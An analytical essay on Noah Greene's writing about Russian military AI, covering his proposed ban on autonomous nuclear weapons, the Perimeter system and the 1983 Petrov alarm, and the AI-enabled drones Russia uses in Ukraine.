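# Noah Greene on Russian military AI and the war in Ukraine

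## Noah Greene and the writing that concerns Russia

Noah Greene is a policy researcher who worked on military uses of artificial intelligence (AI), including Russia's, at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. He worked there in the years after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Both sides in that war have used very large numbers of drones, and software handles some of the flying and aiming. Greene seems to have published nothing about those drones. His one extended discussion of Russia is *AI Nuclear Weapons Catastrophe Can Be Avoided* (2023), an essay about nuclear weapons for the legal and security website Lawfare. Most of what CNAS has published on Russian military AI is by another analyst, Samuel Bendett.

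Greene earned a first degree in political science at the University of Alabama and a master's in public policy and administration at Northwestern University, where he also worked as a teaching assistant. His CNAS staff biography, *Noah Greene*, lists foreign-policy decisions, international negotiations and European affairs among his research subjects at Northwestern. He was a project assistant at CNAS in March 2023 and a research assistant by February 2024, a post he still held in May 2024. By late 2025 CNAS listed him as a former staff member.

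### The CNAS project

Greene's post belonged to the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Stability project, which several CNAS programs run together with money from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization. Part of his job was to coordinate the project with four of those programs and the think tank's executive vice president. In *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Stability*, CNAS gives two main reasons for the project: AI systems can fail, sometimes in unexpected ways, and what one country does with its military affects others, which can make relations between them less stable.

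Three of the project's five lines of work cover control over the computing power behind advanced AI, the prevention of catastrophic failures, and the testing of AI systems at the US Department of Defense. The other two cover China and Russia. CNAS says American policymakers worry about Chinese military AI but don't understand well how China might use it. It describes Russia as very willing to put automation and autonomy into its forces, "often despite shortfalls in performance". In its work on Russia, CNAS aims to understand how Moscow makes decisions about AI, how it might use AI in its military, and how that would affect stability between Russia and the United States.

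If that premise is right, it matters a good deal, because a military that sends out unfinished machines can cause accidents that a more patient one would avoid, even if its engineers are just as good. But CNAS gives no example alongside the claim, which covers automation in general and not only AI. Automation includes any machine that carries out a fixed routine, so a robotic vehicle that breaks down in the field may contain no machine learning.

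Bendett is more cautious in CNAS's *The Role of AI in Russia's Confrontation with the West* (2024). He found it hard to establish whether Russia's Ministry of Defense had used AI-enabled weapons in Ukraine. He also suggested that the further Russia believes it has fallen behind the West in technology, the more risk it may accept in deploying AI in the future. That is a plausible forecast about a government under pressure, but a weaker claim than the one on the project's own page.

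### What Greene published

The Lawfare essay appeared on March 1, 2023. Greene argues that the five permanent members of the UN Security Council (the P5: the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom) should lead negotiations on banning the research and development of nuclear weapons that AI could fire without a person fully in control. The essay discusses Russia as the successor to the Soviet Union, which built the nuclear retaliation system Perimeter, and as one of three countries Greene would start the talks with. Greene mentions the war in Ukraine because it revived the fear of a nuclear exchange, but does not discuss how either army was fighting it.

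In July of that year, CNAS published a full-length report, *U.S.-China Competition and Military AI* (2023), which its press release credited to Jacob Stokes and Alexander Sullivan, "with Noah Greene" (CNAS, 2023). Stokes is deputy director of the think tank's Indo-Pacific program, and Sullivan was an adjunct fellow there. Testifying before a US government commission on relations with China, Stokes (2024) called it "my CNAS report" before giving the same credit. Greene seems to have had a supporting role. The credits do not show which passages he drafted, so it would be a mistake to attribute any of the report's judgments to him alone.

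The question in the report is how military AI could raise the risk of armed conflict or nuclear war between the United States and China. The writers trace five routes by which this might happen:

- separate improvements in Chinese capabilities that together give China a military edge
- effects on decision-making and on the information leaders receive
- uncrewed autonomous systems
- intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance
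- command, control and communications

They want the United States to hold back China's military AI through narrow measures, build up its own, and negotiate with China on reducing the risks.

Russia comes up once in the summary and introduction, in a note about wording. The writers drew their definition of "strategic risks" partly from a joint statement that the American and Russian presidents issued in June 2021, eight months before the invasion of Ukraine. They preferred the phrase to "strategic stability", which has many competing definitions. Some of the five routes would presumably apply to any pair of nuclear-armed rivals, including Russia and the United States, but that would be the reader's own inference, since the writers set out to analyze Chinese policy and the rivalry between Beijing and Washington.

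In *UK Versus EU*, an article for the online outlet Tech Policy Press, Greene (2024) compared two ways of regulating AI. The British government planned to regulate sector by sector, and only where it saw a need. The European Union had chosen one broad law, the AI Act, which sorts AI systems by risk and bans some of them. Greene preferred the British approach because it left companies freer to innovate and the government freer to adjust. The article does not mention Russia.

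The article gives some indication of how he thinks about risk. Greene objected that the EU was inclined to give up innovation "for the sake of a hypothetical future", since most of the dangers people attributed to AI had not yet appeared in a form that called for hard rules across every sector. A year earlier, he had asked the nuclear powers to ban a class of weapon before anyone was known to have built it. The two positions are consistent if the case for a rule depends on the size of the possible harm, and in the Lawfare essay he does single out AI-enabled nuclear weapons for their "civilization-destroying nature". But he does not address, in either piece, the tension between opposing strict rules for hypothetical dangers and seeking a ban on a hypothetical weapon.

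His second article for Tech Policy Press, *Will France Be the AI Hub of Continental Europe?* (2024), deals with French labor law, the supply of engineers and the shortage of capital. It does not mention Russia either. Greene mentions the military only once, near the end, where he writes that success in AI could add to France's military strength as armed forces build the technology into their systems. CNAS also lists his article *The EU AI Act could hurt military innovation in Europe*, which, judging by its title, is about European rules and armed forces.

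Greene came closer to discussing Russia in an interview quoted in *France Is Reaching for the Stars in Artificial Intelligence* (Louis, 2024), a report for the German broadcaster DW. He said that only the leaders in AI would "control the keys to the castle" and decide how autocracies use the technology, but he named no autocracy. The remark is clearly relevant to Russia, which is under Western export controls. However, he made it while discussing France and the EU, and it is too general to count as a view on sanctions against Russia.

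Greene's signed writing on Russia consists of parts of one essay. He does not appear to have published an article devoted to Russia, Ukraine, sanctions or drones in Lawfare, Tech Policy Press or Encompass Europe, the outlets named in his CNAS biography. His biographies can give the impression that he has written more, because both CNAS and the Tech Policy Press contributor page, *Noah Greene*, put Russia on his research agenda. An agenda describes what someone is working on, and a research assistant may do a good deal of work that never carries his name, but Greene can be held only to what he signed.

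### Who wrote about Russia at CNAS

CNAS's July 2023 digest, *Sharper*, which Greene compiled with a colleague, Anna Pederson, has separate entries on nuclear weapons and on AI in the war between Russia and Ukraine. The first is Greene's Lawfare essay. The second is an article by Bendett, who described AI as a key tool for making sense of the mass of data from the field.

Bendett had been covering Russia for CNAS well before Greene's essay. He was the featured speaker at the 2020 event recorded in CNAS's *Transcript from Russian Advances in Military Automation and AI* (2020). He is an adjunct senior fellow at CNAS, but his main post is in the Russia Studies Program at CNA, a separate research organization, according to *Samuel Bendett*, a biography published by the think tank CSIS. He specializes in Russian military technology, especially uncrewed and autonomous systems.

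Bendett's 2024 report is the main CNAS study of Russian military AI, and CNAS (2024) named him as its only author. He worked mostly from public statements and Russian-language media, including writing by serving and retired officers, scientists and academics around the Ministry of Defense. He also used two official documents as guides. One is a classified 2014 program for military robotics, whose contents he had to infer. The other is the ministry's concept for weapons that use AI, adopted in July 2022 and made public at the United Nations in March 2023.

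Material of this kind is good evidence of what Russian officials and military thinkers want and argue about, but much poorer evidence of what Russian units have. Bendett acknowledges this, saying that the war had exposed a wide gap between Russian claims and Russian capacity, that he expected the same to hold for AI, and that the amount of public data had shrunk since the invasion. These limits apply to his findings on weapons and sanctions.

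CNAS later described the report on China by Stokes, Sullivan and Greene and the report on Russia by Bendett as parts of one series. The description appears in a note to *Averting AI Armageddon* (2025), a third report in the series, on AI and nuclear weapons in the rivalry among the United States, China and Russia. Greene's essay has nearly the same subject, but this report is by Stokes, Colin Kahl, Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Nicholas Lokker, and its policy recommendations differ from his. Its summary recommends norms, risk-reduction talks and criteria for deciding how and when to keep people involved in nuclear processes, but not the ban that Greene wanted. Greene and his CNAS colleagues evidently reached different conclusions about the same problem with money from the same project, so their claims are best attributed to them by name.

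### Degrees of human control over a weapon

Greene's proposal and Bendett's research both depend on terms for how much of an attack a person still decides. In the simplest case, a pilot steers a small armed drone by remote control and triggers the strike, and the drone decides nothing. Stokes's testimony, which CNAS published as *Military Artificial Intelligence, the People's Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition* (2024), describes a range for uncrewed systems from remote control to machines that choose targets and fire without human control.

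**Human in the loop** means that a person must approve an action before the system takes it. Suppose a drone's software spots a truck in the video and draws a box around it. The drone attacks only if an operator looks at the picture and approves the strike.

A **semiautonomous weapon** does part of its task alone after a person has chosen the target. Here the operator marks a tank on the screen, and the software tracks it and flies the drone the last stretch, even if jamming cuts the radio link. Once the link is gone, nobody can call the drone off if a bus pulls up beside the tank.

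A **fully autonomous weapon** selects and attacks targets without a person approving each attack. For example, a person might launch a drone toward a stretch of road with instructions to hit armored vehicles. The drone then searches, classifies a shape as an armored vehicle, and strikes it without anyone checking that particular vehicle first.

These categories overlap somewhat. A semiautonomous drone keeps a human in the loop for the choice of target but not for the final seconds, so a promise to keep humans in the loop is vague unless it specifies which actions need approval. The terms also describe how much people have delegated, not how sophisticated the software is. A crude drone that homes in on any source of heat may attack without permission, even if one with excellent image recognition may still wait for it.

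Greene ranked nuclear weapons in much the same way. He considered the most extreme use of AI to be a nuclear system that identifies targets and fires on them without human approval, followed by one that fires independently after a person has locked in the target. In 2023 he wrote that neither was known to exist. However, he called Perimeter, a system the Soviet Union had put into service, "semiautonomous."

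## Russia's Perimeter system and Greene's proposed ban on autonomous nuclear weapons

Greene's Lawfare essay starts from the US Department of Defense's October 2022 promise to keep a human in the loop for every action critical to informing or carrying out a president's decision to begin or end the use of nuclear weapons. Greene called this a valuable first step that other nuclear powers should follow, but he thought it was not enough because a government can drop a promise when circumstances change. He argued that the American military could make this one partly because it did not see its rivals building nuclear weapons that work without people.

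Britain and France had already made similar promises. Herbert Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, quotes a British strategy of June 2022 and a statement that France endorsed that July, both committing to human control. So when Greene wrote, Russia and China were the only P5 members that had not made such a promise.

Greene thought states avoid binding limits because they fear giving up the advantage of adopting a useful AI system first, or shutting themselves out of a technology that their enemies may adopt. He cited the UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), which had produced 11 nonbinding principles and no treaty, as a sign that governments saw the whole problem as one for the future.

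The war in Ukraine made a ban more urgent for Greene. Vladimir Putin had used nuclear signaling to deter the West from intervening, Russia and the United States had both invested in hypersonic missiles, and China was enlarging its arsenal. Greene wanted the United States, Russia and China to talk first. If the three showed a basic desire for an agreement, they would hold a summit with the rest of the P5, which would then lead the nuclear-armed states to a ban on research and development of semiautonomous and fully autonomous nuclear weapons. He wrote that either kind could be catastrophic and that both would make an accidental release more likely.

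Greene illustrated the danger with a scenario set in 2050. Russia and China have modernized their arsenals and deployed some semiautonomous and fully autonomous missile systems. The Pentagon abandons its promise and invests in similar systems. North Korea, now led by Kim Jong Un's sister Kim Yo Jong, fears her assassination and the loss of its government in a single strike. It deploys evasive hypersonic nuclear missiles that can launch on their own if their sensors detect the seismic shock of an attack. Any of these weapons might malfunction.

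### How Perimeter works

Perimeter is the only existing system Greene gives as an example. In his account, a person switches the system on, and sensors then determine whether someone has attacked the country. If they indicate an attack, the system checks with the leadership. If nobody answers, a designated official decides whether to launch.

Pavel Podvig, who runs a research project on Russian nuclear forces, gives a fuller account. According to Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, the Soviet procedure went roughly like this:

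1. The early-warning network raised an alarm, and a duty officer at the General Staff set up a conference call among the political and military leaders.
2. If they agreed, the leaders sent a "preliminary command". This launched nothing. In peacetime the missile forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order, and the preliminary command opened the channels for one. It also authorized at least one reserve command post to give the order later, under certain conditions.
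3. The General Staff waited for confirmation of the attack, normally nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Surviving leaders could then order a launch or decide against it.
4. If the leaders and the General Staff's central post were gone, and the reserve post had confirmed both that loss and the explosions, the reserve post could order the launch itself.
5. Perimeter then sent up command missiles, which carried the order directly to individual silos and bypassed every level of command in between.

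Strictly speaking, Perimeter is a communication system, one of several that could deliver a launch order. Greene and Podvig agree on the most important point, that a person makes the final decision. But Greene writes that Perimeter would launch the arsenal "without express guidance from central command", which is true only of the final order, because the leaders would have had to authorize the reserve post beforehand.

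In an older account, people have much less to do. Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, described a Soviet exercise on November 13, 1984, in which a radio station near Moscow sent a launch order to a communications rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site. The rocket flew within radio range of missiles in Kazakhstan and relayed the order, and one of them launched from its silo toward a test area in Kamchatka. In a real war, Blair wrote, the General Staff would first send the station part of the codes that unlock the missiles. Electronic devices would detect nearby nuclear explosions and the loss of contact with the General Staff, and the apparatus would compose the launch order. A small team had to be present for "certain mechanical procedures", but everything else was automatic, and the missiles could fire without help from their local crews.

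Blair had interviewed Russians who designed and operated the system, and American officials confirmed key details, so his account deserves some weight. Podvig, writing three decades later, could also draw on Soviet documents, which are better evidence on whether a machine could order a launch. They show that officials in the 1980s discussed a fully automatic mode, which the country would switch on in a period of threat after warning its adversary. Too few leaders supported the idea, and the system never operated that way. However, Podvig says outsiders do not know how much freedom the officers at the reserve post would have. If their orders were to launch whenever the conditions were met, his account and Blair's would differ fairly little in practice.

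Analysts disagree about how to describe the system. RAND, the American research organization, calls "Dead Hand" an automated system that needs no real-time command from national leaders, and has treated the possibility that it falsely indicates an attack as one of three paths to an accidental nuclear war. But a Wired article quoted in WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* cites two of its builders, Yarynich and Zheleznyakov, as saying that it was meant to stop an overeager Soviet leader from launching too early in a crisis. A leader who is sure that the country can strike back even after his death has less reason to act on a doubtful warning.

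This is a serious complication for Greene, who presents Perimeter only as a danger. If its builders were right that it lets leaders wait, getting rid of it could make Russia quicker to fire. But their argument holds only if the system can tell a real attack from a false one and leaders trust it enough to wait in a crisis.

Russia has kept working on its nuclear command and control. Russian Defense Policy's *"Dead Hand" Alive and Modernized?* translates an Interfax headline saying that Perimeter had been modernized. The article under that headline reported on an interview with Viktor Yesin, a retired general of the missile forces. The Moscow Times (2020) reported that in November 2020 Putin urged officials to keep upgrading the command systems, however modern they already were. Neither report is evidence that Russia has added AI to these systems.

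### The false alarm of September 1983

Greene's other historical case is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel who was on duty at the command center for early-warning satellites on the night of September 26, 1983. The satellite system had formally entered service only nine months earlier. A computer algorithm reported one missile launch from the United States and, a few minutes later, several more. The crew checked the equipment and software and found no fault, but the visual picture from the satellites did not confirm a launch. Petrov reported the alarm as false.

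He gave several reasons. A surprise attack seemed unlikely to him even in a tense year, he did not think the United States would begin one with a handful of missiles, and he knew that the system was new and gave false alarms. An investigation reportedly found that the software had misread the signal in difficult lighting.

Podvig calls the danger in the Petrov incident "somewhat exaggerated", though Petrov is popularly credited with preventing a nuclear war. The alarm seems to have gone automatically up to the General Staff, as earlier alarms had, and there is no evidence that anyone there was considering acting on it. At worst, the leaders would have sent the preliminary command. Petrov's judgment helped, but others would probably have recognized the error without him.

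Greene argues that the case shows the odds of disaster grow when no human is firmly in control. Podvig's account supports this but credits more people than Petrov. In the mid-1970s, a technical fault sent about thirty Soviet missile command centers an order to go on combat alert. Only one obeyed. The others worked out that the order was a mistake because they knew things that were not in the data. Lin makes the same point with an American incident of November 1979, in which a training tape got into a live warning computer. An AI system with only the sensor data would almost certainly have taken the tape for a real attack, since a realistic tape reproduces what the sensors would show in one.

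The software that failed in 1983 gave warnings but did not choose targets and could not fire weapons, so a ban on autonomous nuclear weapons would not have covered it. A modern state could use AI at every stage between the satellite and the president and still comply with Greene's treaty, as long as the president made the launch decision. Lin describes such an arrangement and finds it "hardly reassuring", because the leader's only information would come from the machine, and people tend to trust computers too much.

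This matters more now that Russia's published doctrine allows launching on a warning. Under the 2020 version, Russia reserves the right to use nuclear weapons if it receives reliable data that ballistic missiles are heading for Russia or its allies. In November 2024, Moscow extended this to a massive launch of aircraft and other air and space weapons. Podvig thinks Russia's main aim may be to make an attacker less certain, and that its procedures probably still require waiting for explosions before launching. If he is wrong, the quality of Russia's warning software matters much more than it did in Petrov's time.

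### What the ban would cover

As Greene words it, the ban would probably not cover Perimeter. It applies to the research and development of "AI-enabled" weapons, and Soviet engineers devised Perimeter in the 1970s and had it in service by the mid-1980s. Checking for explosions and dead communication lines does not require machine learning. Elsewhere in the essay, though, Greene describes the aim as banning nuclear weapons in which a human operator is "not fully in control". Under that wording, the type of computer would not matter, and Perimeter's legality would depend on what the officers at the reserve post are free to decide, which outsiders do not know.

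Russia could also object to being singled out. According to Blair, the United States dealt with the same problem by giving military commanders advance authority to retaliate if they lost contact with the national leadership and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. That arrangement keeps humans in the loop at every stage, but it also allows a nuclear war without a new decision by the president.

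Semiautonomous nuclear weapons are difficult to ban for a different reason. Greene describes them as systems that fire by themselves at a target a person has already locked in. Read loosely, that description could cover much of what the nuclear powers have now, because an ordinary ballistic missile, once its crew has launched it, flies by itself to a target that people chose earlier. Greene presumably means that the machine determines when to launch, and a treaty would have to specify this.

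Greene suggests that the ability of Russia's hypersonic missiles to evade defenses "may very well include some form of machine learning", with optical sensors that let a warhead spot and dodge interceptors. He gives no evidence for this. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), a guest commentary, comes closest to supporting him. It states that hypersonic gliders such as Russia's Avangard use AI-enabled technologies, including adaptive flight control and advanced navigation. But it discusses Avangard together with a Chinese and an American weapon and cites no technical evidence about Avangard itself. Adaptive control also need not involve machine learning, and the commentary does not mention sensors that recognize interceptors.

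Even if he is right, software that steers a warhead around a defense does not decide whether to launch it. The commentary's concern about gliders is that they could cut a leader's decision time from roughly 15 to 30 minutes to less than ten. They fly no faster than ordinary long-range missiles, but they maneuver around sensors and so get much closer before anyone detects them. The shorter decision time would be dangerous even if the gliders carried no AI.

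Poseidon, an uncrewed nuclear-armed torpedo, might have been a better Russian example for Greene. Chris McGuire, who worked on Russian nuclear arms control at the State Department and has negotiated with Moscow, recalled in ChinaTalk's 2026 podcast *Nukes and AI* that American officials were concerned such a weapon could lead to accidental use. McGuire was skeptical of banning autonomous weapons in general, but said he would be comfortable, for the foreseeable future, with a clear ban on fully autonomous nuclear ones because their military value is probably small. His position is close to half of Greene's proposal.

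### Verifying a treaty, and whom it would bind

Greene argued that Russia, China and the West could reach an agreement despite their hostility, as the Cold War powers had. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting nuclear tests in 1963, a year after the Cuban missile crisis, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968. He argued that in each case the governments decided that the danger outweighed what they would gain from unrestricted weapons development.

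This is a good reply to the claim that enemies cannot make treaties, but it doesn't address verification, where the comparison is weakest. As Lin points out, states could generally see the arms they were limiting. Satellites can show a country building submarines and missile silos or testing missiles, but AI development happens indoors. An inspector cannot tell what a computer does without seeing the code actually running on it, and a determined government could easily disguise the purpose of that code. Lin concludes that any agreement limiting AI in nuclear command and control would be "fundamentally unverifiable".

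The NPT is no easier to copy. In an essay for the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment explains that inspectors can account for the enriched uranium and plutonium that a bomb requires. AI has no equivalent material. Computing power is the usual candidate, but a system's danger also depends on its data, training and design, and private companies make and sell most of the hardware.

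Greene wants to ban research as well as deployment, which makes verification even harder because the same image-recognition research may serve a warning satellite, a drone or a car. His theory of why states hold back also weakens his case. If they fear that a rival will secretly get ahead, a treaty that cannot expose cheating would not remove that fear. Lin would instead rely on governments to restrain themselves and use AI only where mistakes do little harm, people have time to review the output, and the rest of the system can run without it. But this depends on promises that a government can withdraw, which was Greene's original complaint. An unverifiable treaty might still be worth having, because breaking it would do political damage and officials inside each government could appeal to it, but it would not give anyone much assurance about Russia.

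Another problem is that the most frightening weapon in the 2050 scenario belongs to North Korea, which is not one of the P5. Greene uses the P5 as shorthand for the leading nuclear powers and wants them to bring in the others. A P5 agreement could prevent the first half of his scenario, in which Russian and Chinese systems lead the Pentagon to abandon its promise. It would do less to prevent the second half, in which North Korea automates its missiles because it fears losing its leadership in a sudden strike. North Korea would have that fear whatever the P5 signed. The record of the NPT is also discouraging, since North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and later tested nuclear weapons.

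### Diplomacy since the essay

China moved closer to Greene's proposal in November 2024, when Xi Jinping and President Joe Biden jointly affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Pranay Vaddi, who had handled arms control at the White House, said on ChinaTalk that the two governments had put the same sentence into their separate accounts of the meeting. "I wouldn't call it an agreement," he said. The sentence covers only the decision itself, while the American promise of 2022 also covers the actions that inform it. The Center for AI Policy's *Biden and Xi's Statement on AI and Nuclear Is Just the Tip* (2024) pointed out that the statement was not binding, that the two countries had yet to define autonomy, and that the other nuclear states had not joined.

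Russia, by contrast, has voted against UN resolutions on military AI. In November 2024 a committee of the UN General Assembly approved one by 165 votes to 2, with Russia and North Korea against, according to the United Nations. A year later a similar text passed by 167 to 5, and the United States joined Russia in voting no.

On December 1, 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted a separate resolution on nuclear command and control, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). It demands that states maintain human control and oversight over their nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. NHK's *UN Committee Adopts Resolution to Keep Human Control of Nuclear Weapon Systems* (2025) credits the resolution to Mexico and other states. The United States voted against this resolution too, and the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on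 Military Use of AI* counts Russia among the opponents. The votes suggest that Greene's ban would now struggle to win support in Washington as well as in Moscow, though they don't prove that either government wants machines to launch its missiles. The American delegation, for example, objected to one of the texts as a step toward global control of AI.

CNAS had taken a broader view of the problem in *Averting AI Armageddon*, its February 2025 report on the three powers. According to the report, the degree of risk depends on the role of humans, whether an AI system becomes a single point of failure, and whether AI favors attack or defense. On that view, having a human make the launch decision is not enough protection. The 1983 alarm had to pass through several command posts, and a state that merged them into one AI system would lose that safeguard even if its president still made the decision.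 The report also covers AI outside the nuclear forces, such as conventional systems that could draw nuclear ones into a conflict. CNAS expects talks with Russia and China to be difficult because relations are poor and the two countries are coordinating more closely.

### Is launch authority the right worry?

The 2026 commentary in AI Frontiers argues that fear of AI launching nuclear weapons distracts from more likely dangers. In its view, no political leader would let AI make the most important decision of their life, and dictators would be the least willing. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military found none about nuclear decisions. According to the commentary, the greater risk is that people will start a nuclear war, because an AI arms race makes governments feel insecure, AI adds to deception and misjudgment, and faster weapons leave less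 time to think.

The commentary is persuasive about China and the United States, but it has much less evidence about Russia, the one country known to have built something like Perimeter. Soviet officials discussed letting a machine make the launch decision if they were dead, which is different from giving up that decision while alive. The leadership did not adopt the idea, which fits the commentary's argument. McGuire thinks Russia has more reason than the United States to automate, because its leaders do not trust their own people to carry out a launch order. If so, Russia's leaders face the temptation Greene feared, even if they have not yet given in to it.

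Others would keep the rule about launch decisions and add to it. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' February 2026 roundtable wanted clear limits on AI in launch decisions, but they doubted that anyone could build an equivalent of the nonproliferation system and preferred small agreements that could grow. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association takes a position closer to Greene's. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), he calls the human-in-the-loop principle necessary but insufficient and asks the major nuclear states for a formal and ideally binding commitment to keep effective human control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. He would add regular reports on how these states' militaries use AI in nuclear operations, independent audits, and technical barriers that stop AI-enabled actions from escalating toward nuclear use.

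Kimball's version drops the ban on research, the part of Greene's proposal that inspectors would find hardest to check. It also covers warning and planning software, which Greene's does not. It would still require the three governments to talk. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026, and that September Kimball wrote that the Trump administration had failed to engage constructively on nuclear weapons with either Russia or China.

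## Autonomous weapons in Russia's war in Ukraine

Greene wrote in 2023 that governments saw a crisis over lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) as "an issue for the future, not today", a view he thought was mistaken. But his example of an existing weapon was Perimeter rather than any of the drones flying over Ukraine.

In 2022, CNA, the research organization where Bendett works, found no sign in open sources that Russia was using AI in the war. Margarita Konaev, an analyst at Georgetown University, judged in 2023 that neither side was using AI at scale. In 2023 and 2024, Bendett described Russian drones that supposedly had AI functions, but he could not confirm their use in combat.

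Kateryna Bondar, a fellow at CSIS, went much further in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (2026), concluding that Russia "has likely fielded a fully autonomous unmanned system in combat". She was referring to the V2U, a small loitering munition. If she is right, fully autonomous weapons, which governments had been treating as a future problem, were in use within three years of Greene's essay.

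### What AI does in a Russian drone

Most of the AI in Russian drones is there to cope with jamming. An ordinary attack drone sends video to a pilot and receives steering commands by radio, and it often finds its position by satellite. Both armies jam these signals, so a drone that can do part of its work without them is more likely to reach a target.

Software can help a drone navigate by comparing its sensor readings with a stored route. A neural network trained on labeled pictures can also scan the drone's video for shapes that look like vehicles or guns. In the final approach, software tracks one object in the video and steers the drone toward it.

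Target-recognition software can take the choice of target away from the operator, because a program that highlights a truck for a person can also send the truck's position directly to the autopilot.

The Molniya, a cheap attack drone made of foam and plywood, shows how modest this technology can be. Civilian engineers and volunteers first built it in garage workshops, and the state then paid for mass production. Bondar reports that it cost about $300 at first, and about $5,000 with better optics and a satellite link. The operator picks a target and locks on to it. The software then follows a moving object that stands out from its background and corrects the drone's course. The attack continues even if jamming cuts the link.

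The software follows a tank by tracking contrast and motion, without identifying it as a tank, so it could presumably switch to the wrong vehicle if two of them crossed. Russia could avoid jamming by flying the drone on a fiber-optic cable instead, but the cable adds weight and shortens the range. According to Bondar, every mass-produced version of the Molniya now has basic AI functions of this kind. That makes the Molniya a very common semiautonomous weapon.

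### Command software and the human decision

Some of Russia's clearest progress has been in software used on the ground, which Bondar covered in an earlier CSIS report, *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*. The Russian military has worked since the early 2000s on a single automated network to connect sensors, commanders and weapons. A version for frontline units reached production by 2018 but performed badly, with unreliable data links and little resistance to jamming.

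Russian troops in Ukraine made do with civilian products. They used AlpineQuest, a navigation app for hikers, to plan attacks and streamed drone video over Discord, a chat service for gamers. The Russian government banned Discord in 2024, but many units kept using it. In early 2025, a doctored copy of AlpineQuest spread among the troops and sent their locations and files to whoever had planted the spyware.

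Glaz/Groza, a Russian software package whose developer is unknown, now does much of this work. A strike with it goes as follows:

1. A drone operator running Glaz puts the crosshair on a target and marks it with one click.
2. Glaz works out the coordinates and sends them to a teammate's tablet, which runs Groza.
3. Groza calculates the range and angles for the gun from stored firing tables.
4. An officer sends the fire mission to the gun crew.
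5. The drone operator marks where the first shell lands, and Groza calculates a correction.

The time between spotting a target and hitting it has dropped from hours to a few minutes. Very little of this speedup requires AI, since firing tables are ordinary arithmetic. People still choose the target and give the order, but they have far less time to notice a mistake.

Bondar also writes that unmanned systems carry out up to 80 percent of Russian fire missions. The figure comes from an interview with Colonel Sergey Ishtuganov, deputy head of Russia's Unmanned Systems Forces, who said that Russian forces hit roughly 300 targets a day. He has an obvious interest in making his own branch look important, and nobody appears to have checked his numbers independently. Even if accurate, they include drones that a pilot steers all the way. In the same report, Bondar describes Russian drone operations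 as relying on "human-centric control with limited autonomy".

The data that Russia has begun to collect may matter more for autonomy in the long run. In mid-2025, Defense Minister Andrei Belousov ordered a database of enemy losses to drones. In August, staff showed him a system that stores each pilot's footage under a personal number, which makes results harder to fake. The system also adds the footage to training sets for AI, and recognition software needs this kind of material.

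Russian military writers want AI to interpret sensor data and forecast how a battle might go, but they want the commander to make the decisions. They consider image recognition fairly mature, at levels 6 to 9 on a nine-level scale of technical readiness, but rate text analysis at only 1 to 3. In early 2025, some of them estimated that Russia was one and a half to two years behind Ukraine in drone management software.

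This principle of human control applies to decisions made at headquarters and leaves mostly open how a munition may operate in flight. A commander who orders the launch of a drone that finds its own targets has still formally made the decision. Civilian law is unlikely to add a constraint, because a draft AI law that Russia released for public discussion in March 2026 exempts defense and security uses.

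This evidence includes little about ground robots. In June 2025 Putin ordered that Russia's next ten-year armament program make wide use of AI and include ground and naval robots, but the program is classified, and the order doesn't show what units have in the field.

### The Lancet

The Lancet, a loitering munition made by ZALA Aero, shows how hard it is to check claims of autonomy. Russian reports say that ZALA has retrained the drone's neural networks on more and better data so that it can lock on in bad weather and hit a vehicle's weak points. ZALA says that a Lancet hit a Magura V7, a fast Ukrainian naval drone.

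Ukrainian technical specialists told CSIS they doubted that software had guided that last attack, because the drone's movements in the video looked to them like a person was steering it to the end.

A Lancet operator gave somewhat better evidence of AI. He told an interviewer that he could switch on a feature called "Ira" in the last phase of an attack, and that it "takes over and does the job". Bondar connects the name to IRRA, software that ZALA sells for inspecting energy infrastructure and spotting fires, and infers that the military and civilian drones share a system. Her inference is plausible, but it depends mainly on the similar names.

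Even if the operator is entirely right, the Lancet would still be a semiautonomous weapon, because he turns Ira on after the attack has begun. Usually, a reconnaissance drone finds the target and sends video to a ground station, where the crew selects the target and passes its coordinates and picture to the Lancet.

The recovered hardware adds little evidence. Ukrainian military intelligence lists an Nvidia computing module suited to AI from a ZALA 421-16E, which is a different drone. The module is evidence that ZALA's aircraft can carry a capable computer, but Bondar cautions that such parts do not confirm that a drone operates autonomously.

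Launch figures are even less useful for this purpose, because they don't show how many Lancets hit anything, how often the operator switched on Ira, or who chose the target. Russian forces reportedly launched about 400 Lancets and about 2,200 Molniya-2s in September 2025. These numbers suggest that Russia gets more use out of the Molniya-2, a cheap drone with a simple tracker, than out of the Lancet, which costs around $50,000.

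Some advertised autonomy may not exist. Since 2021, another Russian company, Kronshtadt, has promoted Grom, a combat drone that would direct a swarm of up to ten smaller drones. Bondar found no public evidence that such a swarm had flown in combat, and her Ukrainian military contacts could not confirm that one had. Because Russia readily tries out unfinished systems in the war, she takes the lack of evidence as a strong sign that the swarm is still a concept. By August 2025, industry observers thought Kronshtadt was heading for bankruptcy.

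### The V2U

Bondar's argument that the V2U drone is a fully autonomous weapon is based mainly on drones recovered in October and November 2025, which had no modem or other means of communication. V2Us that Ukrainians intercepted that June and July had carried modems for the mobile phone network, which an operator could have used to communicate with them. The later drones did have a computer powerful enough to run recognition software, and a laser altimeter that helps the drone follow the terrain without GPS.

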